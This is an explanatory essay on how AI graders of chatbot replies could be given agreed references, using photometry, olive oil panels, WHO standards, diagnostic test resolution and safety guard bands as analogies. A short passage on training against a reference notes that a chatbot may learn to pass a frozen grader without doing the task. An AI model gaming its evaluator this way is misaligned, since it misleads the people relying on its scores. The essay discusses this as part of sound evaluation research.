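Plasma from eleven people contains a physical substance, whatever value WHO assigns to it. The candela, the SI unit of luminous intensity, depends on human judgment more directly. A watt of green light looks much brighter than a watt of deep red, so anyone measuring brightness has to know how sensitive the eye is to each wavelength. People differ in this. Photometry, the measurement of visible light, therefore uses an agreed curve, V(λ), which equals 1 at the wavelength where the eye is most sensitive and falls toward 0 at both ends of the spectrum. The total light from a lamp, in lumens, is

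luminous flux = 683 × ∫ P(λ) V(λ) dλ

where P(λ) is the lamp's power at each wavelength, in watts per unit of wavelength. One watt at the peak of the curve gives 683 lumens, and one watt where the curve stands at 0.1 gives 68.

The curve came from people comparing lights. For *Visibility of Radiant Energy*, a 1923 study for the US Bureau of Standards, Gibson and Tyndall had 52 observers match the brightness of two patches of light. Comparing red directly with green is very unreliable, so each pair of patches differed only slightly in wavelength. Multiplying the ratios from successive pairs gave a curve for each observer across the spectrum. By then, researchers had tested more than 250 people in several studies, and the studies' averages differed enough that settling on one curve was hard. Gibson and Tyndall proposed a compromise that fitted the combined data better than the curve then in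 use. The International Commission on Illumination adopted a standard curve in 1924.

Since then nobody has needed an observer to measure a lamp. BIPM's *Principles Governing Photometry* (2019) states that the conventions are meant to let laboratories measure by purely physical methods and still get results that adequately match visual experience. If a report does not name a curve, readers are to assume V(λ). Researchers may use another curve but must identify it in the name of the quantity, as in "CIE 2015 luminous flux".

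The standard curve is also known to be wrong. *A Mathematical Framework for Comparing Photometric Observers* (Bergen and Schneider, 2025) explains that the curve substantially underestimates the eye's response to blue light. The Commission published a better match to human vision in 2015, but adopting it would change the stated output of most white lamps by about 5%. Laboratories would have to replace or correct instruments, and regulators would have to rewrite standards. Bergen and Schneider expect the transition to take nearly a generation and cause considerable confusion.

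In a 2024 presentation, *Adopt Cone Fundamentals to the Kcd definition*, Ohno calculated the effect for 187 commercial lamps and found an average increase of 5.0%. Lowering the constant from 683 to 648.6 would cancel nearly all of the average increase, but individual lamps would still change by different amounts. Experts at a workshop that year tentatively concluded that the question needed more research.

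Even a perfect average would not describe everyone. Sensitivity to blue light changes with age, and Bergen and Schneider show that these changes are much larger than the difference between the old curve and the proposed one, which represents a 32-year-old. There are good reasons to choose one observer for everybody, but they don't imply that a 70-year-old who sees differently is seeing incorrectly.

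### Olive oil panels

Photometry replaced its observers with a table of numbers, but grading olive oil still requires people. Under European Union law, an oil can be sold as extra virgin only if it passes chemical tests and a trained panel finds it fruity and free of defects such as rancidity. The panels follow a method from the International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body.

In one of the tests for joining a panel, the panel leader removes a sample from a series of increasingly strong dilutions, and the candidate has to put it back in the right place by smell or taste. In an official tasting, eight to twelve tasters work separately and mark the strength of each attribute on a 10 cm line. The leader takes the median for each attribute. An oil with a fruitiness median above zero is extra virgin if the median for its strongest defect is zero, and virgin, a lower grade, if that defect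 median is above zero but no more than 3.5.

With eight tasters, the median can be zero even if three of them taste a defect. Those three may not be mistaken, but the median still determines the classification. The method also limits how much the tasters' scores may vary. If a panel contradicts the label, the producer can ask for two other approved panels to assess the oil, and the label stands only if both confirm it. To keep the panels consistent with one another, the Council sends them the same oils every year and compares their results.

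This gives the panels a test of each judge before the work begins, physical examples of each defect, a fixed rule for handling disagreement, and an appeal, all of which HealthBench's physicians lacked. The panels still have no standard outside human taste, because even the appeal is decided by more tasters.

### What a convention for graders could look like

The closest equivalent of an olive oil panel would be a fixed rubric and a panel of trained physicians. Candidates would practise on replies whose grades the organizers had agreed on, and would have to reproduce those grades before joining. Independent panels would regularly grade the same replies so that the organizers could notice when one panel's grading drifted. The arrangement can handle new kinds of replies, but it is expensive, and the standard depends partly on the habits of people who eventually leave.

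An archive of graded outputs would work more like the WHO ampoules. Suppose a medical association stores 1,000 chatbot replies and declares that 600 of them are suitably cautious. Two teams then run their graders on the archive.

| | Passes, of the 600 good replies | Passes, of the 400 bad replies | Pass rate for the team's own chatbot | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's grader | 540 | 80 | 62% | 60% |
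| Team B's grader | 570 | 160 | 67.5% | 50% |

Team B's chatbot appears better only because its grader is more lenient. Correcting both pass rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using error rates from the archive, reverses the order. The corrected rates are in the same unit, as the Chinese and American antibody values were, whether or not anyone can prove that the 600 replies deserve to pass. The correction requires the archive to be commutable with each chatbot's replies, just as a reference serum must be commutable with patients' blood.

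The simplest convention would be a frozen grader, a particular model whose verdicts count as correct. The parties would have to fix its weights, instructions, software and settings. Anyone with a copy could then repeat the measurement, much as anyone can use the table of V(λ). Any leniency or harshness in its grading would become part of the definition, like the standard observer's weak response to blue. This only works if the parties can keep the model, because a grader that a company offers through its own servers can disappear when the company retires it.

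### One benchmark and three graders

Something like a frozen grader already exists informally, since OpenAI's published HealthBench scores use GPT-4.1. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) instead scored their own medical models with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. To see what difference this made, they also scored gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published results. They had a third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grade the same answers.

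| Grader | All conversations | Hard subset | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's result) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

With Gemma as the grader, the score was 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 6.4 points lower on the Consensus subset, which uses only the 34 criteria that many conversations share. OpenAI had graded a different set of answers from the same model, so the answers could explain some of the difference. The two lower rows don't have this problem, and they still differ by 9.4 points on the full benchmark and 5.9 on Consensus.

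Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that no single constant can convert one grader's scores into another's, because Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on criteria shared across conversations. They therefore compare models only under the same grader and do not compare their scores with published ones. A photometrist who reports results for a different observer under a different name is doing the same thing.

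Measuring agreement with physicians would not have revealed the problem. On OpenAI's set of physicians' judgments, Gemma reached a macro-F1 of 0.698, slightly above the 0.672 for a physician compared with colleagues and close to the 0.709 reported for GPT-4.1. Two graders can both match physicians about as well as another physician does and still score the same model six points apart. Anyone who wants to compare results from different laboratories therefore has a practical reason to name one grader and keep it.

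### Comparable results that may be wrong

The obvious objection is that a convention makes results comparable but not true. If a frozen grader misses dangerous doses, every team that uses it will consistently miss them. This is a good reason to reject a purely conventional reference for the criterion that a reply contain no false statements, because a wrong dose is still unsafe even if developers agree to accept it.

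The complaint is weaker for "suitably cautious", where there may be no true grade for a convention to get wrong. But the choice of convention still affects the results. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had AI graders choose between answers from their trained models and answers from the original ones. For one small model, EuroLLM-9B, the trained version won 34% of comparisons under one grader, 51% under another and 71% under a third. Using any one of these graders throughout would have given a stable verdict on whether the training helped, but the verdict would have depended on the grader chosen.

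Defenders can point out that an arbitrary unit may still support sound decisions. Fertility clinics measure anti-Müllerian hormone, which indicates how many eggs a woman has left. *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* reports that the origins of the nanogram laboratories use for it are unclear, and manufacturers passed the unit from one test to the next by measuring the same serum. Yet doctors use the result of one such test to calculate the dose of a fertility drug. The patient needs the unit to stay the same as it was when researchers worked out the dosing rule. If someone corrected the nanogram without changing the rule, patients would get the wrong dose.

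A caution score could work the same way if a health service had first studied how patients fared with chatbots at different scores. Without such a study, a threshold of 80 on an arbitrary scale is also arbitrary.

### Training against the reference

A developer can train a chatbot on a public archive or have a frozen grader score millions of trial replies. As with mechanical checks, the chatbot may then learn to pass without doing the task. Blood samples can't adapt to the WHO standard in this way, but lamp makers have a mild incentive to design for theirs. V(λ) underweights blue light, so a maker who wants more lumens per watt has a reason to shift power toward green.

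A score can rise for such reasons even if nobody is trying to exploit the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained models that write longer answers than their original versions, and longer answers tend to meet more of HealthBench's criteria. Their largest model gained 10.0 points over its original version. The gain was 4.6 points after an adjustment for length, which subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Another of their models led Google's MedGemma by 1.4 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 2.2 afterwards.

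Keeping part of an archive secret would help, just as olive oil tasters aren't told whose oil they are tasting. But outsiders can't check grades they can't see, so they would have to trust whoever keeps the secret part. A frozen grader is harder to protect because everyone who needs the measurement needs access to it. Its keepers could run it for others and limit how often each developer may use it, but then anyone who wanted to repeat a measurement would need their permission.

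### When the archive falls behind

The WHO antibody standard came from people who had recovered by 2020, and the virus soon changed. China's national standard was 1.9 times weaker against the Alpha variant than against the original strain. *Validation of a Pseudovirus Neutralization Assay for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* describes a laboratory that had worked out its conversion to International Units with the original strain, then had to adapt and revalidate its test for two Omicron variants. The ampoules had become less representative of what laboratories needed to measure, even though they had not deteriorated.

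Chatbots change quickly, so a grader that catches the mistakes in an archive of replies from 2026 may miss the subtler mistakes of later models. Freezing the grader makes this worse, because it may eventually have to grade replies that are beyond its capabilities.

Manufacturers that maintain their own reference materials often keep some patient samples from the old set and use them to assign values to the new one, as Theodorsson describes. The medical association could do the same by having one panel grade 200 old replies together with 1,000 new ones. If the panel passed noticeably more of the old replies than its predecessor did, the association could correct for the new panel's leniency. But each renewal adds uncertainty. If every renewal adds an independent uncertainty of 1 percentage point to the pass rate, nine renewals add 3 points, so an archive renewed annually could drift by several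 points in a decade even if no one makes a mistake.

### Who decides, and where graders stand now

A convention also needs someone with the authority to set it, renew it and refuse changes that would suit one party. Possolo and colleagues note that organizations get authority over traceability by law or by mutual agreement. WHO has this authority for International Units, and governments have given it to the olive oil panels. No organization has it for AI graders. OpenAI chose HealthBench's grader, but it also sells models that HealthBench ranks, and other laboratories can substitute their own grader.

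In ISO 17511's terms, AI graders are at level 6 at best. A developer typically picks its own outputs, experts and rubric, and nothing links the resulting grades to another developer's. Theodorsson lists what a manufacturer at this level has to document, including where the reference materials came from, exactly what they are meant to represent, and how the manufacturer keeps values consistent when it replaces the materials. The chatbot team's 200 labelled replies do not qualify for level 6 until the team has documented the same things about them.

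The comparison with medical tests is only an analogy. ISO (2020) excludes results that are only categories or ranks, with no magnitude, and a verdict of "suitably cautious" is such a result. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, add that experts' consensus labels do not automatically become a higher-order reference, and that a carefully curated dataset is still not a certified reference material. Publishing HealthBench's physician judgments would therefore not be enough to move graders up to level 4. Developers would also have to accept a common set of outputs with assigned grades and stated uncertainties, and a body that is not one of the competitors would have to maintain it.

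Level 5 is probably easier to reach. Several developers could run their graders on the same outputs, agree on target scores, and publish a formula that converts each grader's scores to the common scale. Since Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some HealthBench criteria and stricter on others, the developers would need a separate formula for each type of criterion, and a new set whenever a developer changed its grader.

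## Whether a grader can be shown to be better than its experts

The chatbot team's grader disagreed with the physicians' majority on 30 of 200 replies. It failed 18 that the majority had passed and passed 12 that the majority had failed. The agreement rate counts all 30 against the grader, even if the grader failed one of the 18 because of a dangerous dose that the physicians overlooked.

This hardly matters while the grader is much worse than its experts, because most disagreements are then its own mistakes. As the grader improves, a larger share are the experts' mistakes, but the agreement rate doesn't show how large that share is. The five views of the reference imply different results from a careful second look at the 30 replies.

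| Reference | What a second look at the 30 replies should find |
|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Other physicians mostly side with the majority. The grader can at best be as good as a physician. |
| Range of acceptable grades | Physicians accept both grades for many of the 30, so often neither side was wrong. |
| True grade estimated from votes | Further raters with independent errors reveal which side was right more often. |
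| Checks and outcomes | The clinical literature settles the disputes about false statements, perhaps in the grader's favour, but not those about caution. |
| Convention | The majority is right wherever it followed the agreed procedure. The grader can only be more consistent than a physician. |

### The chlamydia tests

Medical researchers argued over the same problem in the 1990s. Laboratories had long diagnosed chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, by growing the bacterium in cell culture. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) explains that culture almost never gives a positive result for an uninfected person but misses some infections. Newer tests that amplify the bacterium's DNA could detect infections that culture missed. Researchers who used culture as the reference counted each of those detections as a false positive.

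Many researchers tried to correct this with discrepant analysis:

1. Test every specimen with both the new test and culture.
2. Where the two results differ, run a third test, called the resolver.
3. Where the resolver contradicts culture, replace culture's result with the resolver's, then recalculate the new test's accuracy.

The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, because nobody retests the specimens on which the first two tests agreed. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates this with 220 invented patients whose true condition is known.

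| New test | Old test | Patients | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver finds the new test right on eight of the nine disagreements, which raises apparent agreement to 99.5%. The new test then seems to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 98%, but it actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%. Both tests missed six patients with the condition, and discrepant analysis doesn't find them because it rechecks only disagreements. FDA points out that even resolving disagreements by coin toss would raise apparent agreement, in this example to about 98% on average.

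Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, warned that discrepant analysis overstates accuracy even when the resolver is perfect. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) partly defended the method, finding that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. The result for sensitivity depended critically on whether culture was perfectly specific or only almost so.

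Alonzo and Pepe proposed a different reference and tried it on 324 patients from clinics in China and Taiwan. The test under evaluation detected the bacterium's proteins, and the resolver was a DNA test.

| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 87.0% | 97.7% |
| Culture, corrected by discrepant analysis | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Positive on culture or the DNA test | 82.8% | 99.0% |

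The last reference requires a DNA test for everyone with a negative culture, including 294 patients who had also tested negative on the new test. Two of them tested positive for DNA. If nine had tested positive, the new test's sensitivity would have been only 67%. This combined reference can still be wrong, but it doesn't depend on the new test's result.

Discrepant analysis is still used because it is cheap. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* used it to save money and time. When the new test and the comparison test disagreed, the researchers ran a third test and took the majority result, so the new test helped to set the reference it was judged against.

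### Closer to a physician than another physician is

Gemma-4-31B scored a macro-F1 of 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705) on HealthBench's physician judgments, and the physicians scored 0.672, which appears to put the grader ahead of its experts. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared Gemma's verdicts with those of each physician who had judged the same case. They compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other physicians on that case, of whom there was usually only one.

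So Gemma predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician does. A hypothetical example shows why this doesn't make its verdicts more accurate. In a large group of physicians, 85% give the same verdict on any reply, and this majority verdict is wrong on 10% of replies. The table compares several raters with a randomly chosen physician from the group.

| Rater | Agreement with a physician | Accuracy |
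|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Grader that always gives the common verdict | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Perfect grader | 78.0% | 100.0% |
| Grader that repeats every common mistake and is right on 85% of other replies | 75.6% | 76.5% |

The last grader agrees with physicians more often than another physician does, but it is less accurate. It differs from a physician only in that it always makes the group's common mistakes, which a physician sometimes avoids, and this raises its agreement.

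The grader that always gives the common verdict is better than an individual physician because it avoids each physician's own errors. Gemma may lead for the same reason. But the common-verdict grader also scores seven points higher on agreement than the perfect grader.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tested whether graders find errors. A clinician checked 60 items from an early version of their training data and rejected ten. Gemma and Gemini 3.6 Flash found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. Ten items are too few for a reliable rate. The clinician's findings were also the reference, so an error that only the graders found could not count in their favour.

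The choice of cases can also make a grader look as good as its experts. In another part of the study, clinicians chose the better of two answers on criteria such as safety. Their agreement with one another on safety, corrected for chance, was 0.306. Gemma's agreement with them was 0.311 on the 148 pairs where they were unanimous, but 0.204 when measured against every clinician's review. By the second measure, Gemma agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with one another on four of the five criteria.

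### Essays whose award is the reference

University examiners also disagree, and their marks determine students' degrees. OpRaise, a project at three British universities, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays that examiners had already marked. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports that the models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the official mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Across all the essays, the rate was about 44%. This is lower than the average of the three universities' rates, which is about half, because most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan.

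OpRaise acknowledges that official marks are imperfect but treats them as the truth when it looks for bias in the models. It does not report a second, independent set of human marks, so it is hard to know how closely a perfect marker would have agreed with the official ones. Most degree classes are ten marks wide. If essays are spread evenly within a class and official marks have errors with a standard deviation of 5, a perfect marker would match the official class 61% of the time, falling to 44% with a standard deviation of 8. The match rate at Cambridge could therefore come from an excellent marker and noisy official marks, or from a mediocre marker and accurate ones.

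The same doubt applies to what OpRaise calls a central tendency bias. On average, every model marked essays with an official mark of 75 several marks lower, and essays with an official mark of 50 several marks higher. A perfect marker would do this too, because essays with very high official marks include some that examiners marked too generously. If the average mark is 60 and half the variance in official marks is error, essays awarded 75 deserve 67.5 on average, and essays awarded 50 deserve 55.

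Error in the official marks probably doesn't explain all the differences between them and the models' marks. The models' marks were only 0.47 to 0.82 times as spread out as the official marks. If these figures compare standard deviations, a perfect marker would produce a ratio of 0.47 only if nearly four-fifths of the variance in official marks were error. The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and those with a wider vocabulary, while official marks were almost unrelated to length or vocabulary. Random error in the official marks would weaken such a relationship but not remove it, so this is better evidence of a fault in the models.

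Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper that found AI tools typically give higher marks than humans. This is again a comparison with human marks. In OpRaise's data, models gave higher marks than examiners to weak essays and lower marks to strong ones, so the average difference depends on which essays a university supplies.

Independent examiners could help settle the matter by re-marking a sample of the essays without seeing the earlier marks. If they gave an average of 68 to essays first awarded 75, the models' lower marks would look less like a bias. If they gave 75 again, the models would probably be wrong, unless both groups of examiners had the same preferences.

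OpRaise also suggests having AI mark essays alongside an examiner and reviewing the essays where their marks differ widely. This could improve the marks. But if examiners change marks only after such reviews, a university can't use the final marks to show how accurate the AI is, because that would repeat discrepant analysis.

### Reviewing disagreements together with agreements

The FDA recommends testing all the disagreements, along with a random sample of the agreements, against a trustworthy reference. For the chatbot team, this would mean running the week-long check for false statements on all 30 disputed replies and on, say, 34 of the 170 agreed ones. The pharmacologists should receive all 64 in random order, without seeing any earlier verdict. Otherwise they might defer to the physicians, or to a fluent explanation from the grader.

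Suppose the check supports the grader on 20 of the 30 disputed replies and the majority on the other 10. It also shows that both were wrong on 2 of the 34 agreed replies the team checked. Those 34 are a fifth of the 170 agreed replies, so the team estimates that both were wrong on 10 of the 170.

| | Wrong on disputed replies | Wrong on agreed replies (estimate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 10 | 10 | 90% |
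| Physicians' majority | 20 | 10 | 85% |

The five-point difference comes entirely from the disputed replies. On a pass-or-fail question, two raters who agree are either both right or both wrong, so agreed replies don't affect the difference in their accuracy. A team with a reliable check can therefore find out which rater is more accurate by checking only the disputed replies, but it also needs to check agreed replies to estimate how accurate either one is.

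The FDA likewise accepts that a sound resolver can show which test is right more often, but not the relative size of the difference. In its example, the new test made seven fewer mistakes than the old one. Without checking the cases where the two tests agreed, nobody could tell whether mistakes had fallen from fifteen to eight, as they had, or from eight to one.

Thirty disputed replies are too few for a firm conclusion. If the grader and the majority were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about one time in ten. For 21 to 9, the chance is about 4%. Only disagreements help show which is more accurate, so a team that wants to show that the grader is better should collect many more graded replies and run the expensive check mainly on the disputed ones.

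The result is much weaker if another panel of physicians replaces the check. Suppose the grader is right on 20 of the 30 replies, but the new panel learned the same mistaken rule as the first and so makes the same error on 10 of those 20. If the new panel is right on 80% of the remaining 20 replies, it will agree with the grader on about 10 of the 30 and with the first panel on about 20. The team would wrongly conclude that the first panel was more accurate than the grader. The FDA holds that a resolver that is not itself a reference standard provides little or no usable information about the new test's performance.

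### Experts with more time or an AI assistant

A team that can check replies only against expert judgment can try to improve that judgment, most simply by giving the experts more time. The engineers at Meta who missed most of the faulty code changes had spent about five minutes on each, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful engineer could find in a day. Beating hurried experts shows that a grader is better than the people who would otherwise do the work, but not that it is better than the best available expert judgment.

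An AI assistant can also help an expert by pointing out a suspicious sentence or finding the relevant study, but the improved reference may then share the grader's mistakes. Suppose physicians with an assistant are wrong on only 80 of 1,000 replies instead of 150. The grader is also wrong on 80, and 50 of these are the same replies, because the assistant and the grader are similar models. Although the assisted physicians are more accurate overall, their judgments are worse at exposing this grader's errors. The grader agrees with them on 94% of replies but is correct on only 92%.

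Medical laboratories have had the same difficulty with DNA-based panels for stomach infections. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes four studies that used other DNA-based tests to resolve disagreements between the panel and standard methods. The paper doesn't treat these tests as independent of the panel, even though they looked for different parts of the genetic material. They generally supported the panel when only the panel was positive, and they supported the standard methods more often than the panel when only those methods were positive. The tests thus tended to give positive results in both cases, which could mean that most of these infections were real or that the tests were too sensitive.

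To test an assisted reference, a team could take replies it has already checked by other means and record each physician's verdict on them before and after seeing the assistant's advice. The team would then count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. The MT-Bench study showed voters GPT-4's judgments but did not establish which changes of mind would have been improvements. OpRaise raises the same concern about examiners, who may defer to AI marks when their workload is heavy.

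As Hossain and colleagues' results suggest, using an assistant from a different company may not make the errors independent.

### Evidence that experts can check for themselves

A grader can also show that it is right about a particular reply by supplying evidence. Suppose it fails a reply because the recommended dose is twice the maximum in the drug's official leaflet. Physicians who overlooked the dose can read the leaflet and see that they were wrong, without having to trust the grader. Confirming a fault is often much easier than finding it. Axiom's agents similarly refuted a step in a published proof with counterexamples that mathematicians could examine.

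This works better for showing that a reply has a fault than for showing that it has none. For the 18 replies that only the grader failed, the grader can identify the sentence it marked as faulty. For the 12 that only the physicians failed, the team has to ask the physicians what they objected to, then check whether the objection holds. Neither procedure reveals a fault that both the grader and the physicians missed. A grader could supply excellent evidence for a few faults and still be less accurate than the physicians overall, so the team has to count its false alarms and missed faults too.

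Outcomes make it possible to compare a grader directly with experts, because they can show that both were wrong. In the Metaculus comparison, an AI system could have outperformed every professional forecaster even if none of them had agreed with its forecasts.

Meta's software tests could support a similar comparison of graders and engineers. The calibrated grader caught a larger share of faulty changes than either team of engineers did, but the grader and the engineers judged different sets of changes. A fair comparison would give both the same changes and information, and would also count how many correct changes each rejected.

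### Outputs that no expert can evaluate

Some outputs are too hard for any available expert to grade. A research plan may combine specialties that no one person has mastered, or an analysis may be too long for anyone to check in full. A team can measure the grader's agreement with experts only on easier outputs, and has to assume that the grader's accuracy carries over to the harder ones.

The FDA warns about a related problem called spectrum bias. If a study includes only very healthy and very sick people, the new test looks better than it will in practice, because the difficult cases in between are missing. The FDA's remedy is to include those cases, but a team can't do that if its hardest cases have no trustworthy labels.

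One check is whether a grader's performance already declines as cases get harder. GPT-4's agreement with humans on MT-Bench fell when the two models being compared were closely matched, but some of that fall reflects human uncertainty about close cases, so GPT-4's accuracy may have fallen less. OpRaise's results also give little support for extrapolation. In a single subject, the same models did much better at one university than at another, so OpRaise advises each university to test AI marking on its own essays.

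Agreement among graders doesn't show that their marks are accurate. OpRaise's three models had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 means perfect consistency, but their combined marks often fell outside the official class. Claude and Gemini gave identical marks at least 98% of the time when they marked the same essays again on different days. On outputs that experts can't judge, a team would still see this consistency but would have no human marks to check the graders' marks against.

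The best available evidence would come from trying the same step with less qualified experts. The chatbot team could ask junior doctors to set aside the replies they feel unable to judge, then calibrate the grader only on the replies they kept. Specialists would then grade all the replies. If the grader, judged by the specialists' grades, was 92% accurate on the 150 replies the junior doctors kept and 78% accurate on the 50 they set aside, its accuracy would have fallen by 14 points, with a standard error of about 6 points.

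In *ClinConsensus*, the grader trained on physicians' judgments agreed with the senior panel more closely than the mostly junior panel did, which hints at what such a rehearsal might show. If the senior physicians were usually right when the panels differed, the grader may have judged better than the junior physicians. But both panels judged the same cases, and nobody set aside the ones that the junior physicians found too hard.

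A successful rehearsal would still leave doubt about whether the grader can find faults that specialists miss. Specialists recognize the faults that junior doctors miss partly because textbooks describe them, and those textbooks may have been in the grader's training data. The grader is less likely to have learned about a fault that no specialist can yet recognize. The team can repeat the rehearsal with medical students, junior doctors and specialists to see whether the fall in accuracy grows from one level to the next, but it can't measure the fall beyond the specialists until someone finds a way to check replies whose faults specialists can't recognize.

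## What a safety decision can rest on without a primary standard

A health service deciding whether to release a chatbot has to know what its grader's results imply about patients' safety, which usually means comparing a measured figure with a limit. It doesn't have to settle whether the grader is better than its physicians. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, points out that regulations and company commitments already tie major deployment decisions to risk assessments, often through thresholds on test results. Some people think an agreed but uncertain reference is good enough for such decisions, while others think it can only show which of two systems is safer.

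### A result of 3% against a limit of 5%

Suppose the service will release its chatbot only if at most 5% of its answers are harmful. The service's grader reproduces expert labels exactly and flags 600 of 20,000 answers, or 3%, as harmful. The sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the chatbot seems to meet the limit easily.

The grader also reproduces the experts' mistakes, however. If the experts never flag a harmless answer but miss a share m of the harmful ones, then

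true rate = flagged rate / (1 − m)

The true rate of harmful answers is 3.3% if the graders miss 10% of them and 5.0% if the graders miss 40%. Grading another million answers would not narrow this range.

False alarms have the opposite effect, even when they are rare. If the experts also flag 1% of harmless answers, the range falls to between 2.2% and 3.4%. A real grader would add its own errors. RAND lists poor alignment with expert judgments as a known weakness of AI graders, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical subjects.

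### How wide a guard band has to be

A laboratory that tests items against a limit often rejects those that are only just inside it. The margin between the limit and the worst reading the laboratory will accept is called a guard band. Many laboratories make it as wide as the measurement's 95% uncertainty. The acceptance limits that Mimbs calculated leave a guard band of this general kind.

The chatbot's guard band has to cover both the sampling error and the harmful answers that the experts miss. If m is now the largest share they might miss, and the service wants 95% confidence about the sampling, then

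guard band = 5% × m + 1.645 × standard error

| Largest share of harmful answers that experts might miss | Highest flagged rate the service can accept | Guard band (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 4.26% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 3.77% | 1.23 |
| 40% | 2.80% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 1.84% | 3.16 |

If the experts might miss up to 40% of harmful answers, the guard band is about nine times as wide as sampling error alone would require, and the chatbot's 3% is too high. That 3% would be acceptable if the experts missed no more than about 36%. The service therefore needs good evidence that the miss rate is below about 36%, but it doesn't need to know the exact rate.

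The outcome also depends on how the service treats the range from 10% to 40%. When metrologists know only the limits of an error, they often assume that every value in between is equally likely. On that assumption, the probability that more than 5% of answers are harmful is about 3%, and the chatbot passes. If the service instead requires the chatbot to pass even when the experts miss 40%, the chatbot fails.

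This choice would rarely matter for a workshop balance, but here it determines whether patients get the chatbot, and nobody has shown that the experts are as likely to miss 12% of harmful answers as 38%. If they miss 45%, the service will underestimate the harm from every chatbot it tests with them, not just this one.

A decision rule states how to account for a measurement's uncertainty when comparing the result with a limit. The service should fix its rule before it sees the result, or it could choose whichever rule lets the chatbot pass. The certification test in *Noisy but Valid* is one such rule, but in this example the grader matches every expert label, so the test would find no grader errors to correct for and would pass the chatbot.

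### When nobody can bound the misses

The upper figure of 40% was only an assumption. As m approaches 100%, the guard band takes up the whole 5%, and the service can't accept any chatbot. Even a flagged rate of zero wouldn't show that a chatbot is safe, because experts who miss every harmful answer flag none. This is the main argument for rejecting absolute safety claims when no one can say how large the error might be, since no margin is then wide enough.

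Defenders of agreed references reply that the service has to decide anyway, and that withholding a useful chatbot can harm patients too. Nobody seriously thinks that experienced physicians miss 95% of harmful answers. A cautious service could allow for a 60% miss rate and accept only chatbots with a flagged rate below 1.84%, but if the experts actually miss 10%, it will reject a chatbot whose true rate of harmful answers is only 2.1%. Song and colleagues expect better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins.

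The strength of this reply depends on where the experts' experience comes from. Physicians sometimes learn that a colleague overlooked a wrong dose and the patient took it, so they have some basis for estimating how often that happens. Experts who judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a biological weapon have almost no such experience. If they say they miss at most 40% of dangerous answers, that figure is also an expert opinion and may have the same blind spots as their grades. Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

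An uncertain reference can more easily support a decision to withhold a system than a decision to release it. If the grader had flagged 6% of the answers, the chatbot would have exceeded the limit no matter how many more the experts had missed, provided there were few false alarms. The service could check for false alarms by re-examining the 1,200 flagged answers. Checking for misses is much harder, because they could be anywhere among the other 18,800.

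### Measuring what the experts miss

Where the clinical literature can settle whether an answer is harmful, the service can replace the assumed 40% with evidence. At the original flagged rate of 3%, 19,400 answers are unflagged. Suppose pharmacologists run the week-long check on 150 of these, chosen at random, and find none harmful. The service can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of the unflagged answers are harmful. Even if all 600 flagged answers are harmful, that puts the total at no more than 4.9% of the 20,000.

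The service can now make an absolute claim about these answers that doesn't depend on how many harmful ones the experts miss. But the check would take two pharmacologists nearly three years. If they found one harmful answer among the 150, the upper limit would rise to about 6%, and they would have to check more.

The service could save some of this work by choosing which answers to check. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), the grader scores every output and people rate only some. Kim shows how many human ratings a study needs to detect a given effect, and recommends collecting more for the kinds of evaluation where the grader predicts them poorly. The design treats human ratings as the target, but the service could use the week-long check instead.

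A second reference with different weaknesses can also help estimate how many harmful answers the grader misses. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose software that compares doses with official leaflets finds 300 harmful answers, 200 of which the grader had flagged. The grader would then seem to catch two-thirds of harmful answers, and so would the experts it copies. The 600 flagged answers would be two-thirds of a total of 900, or 4.5% of all answers.

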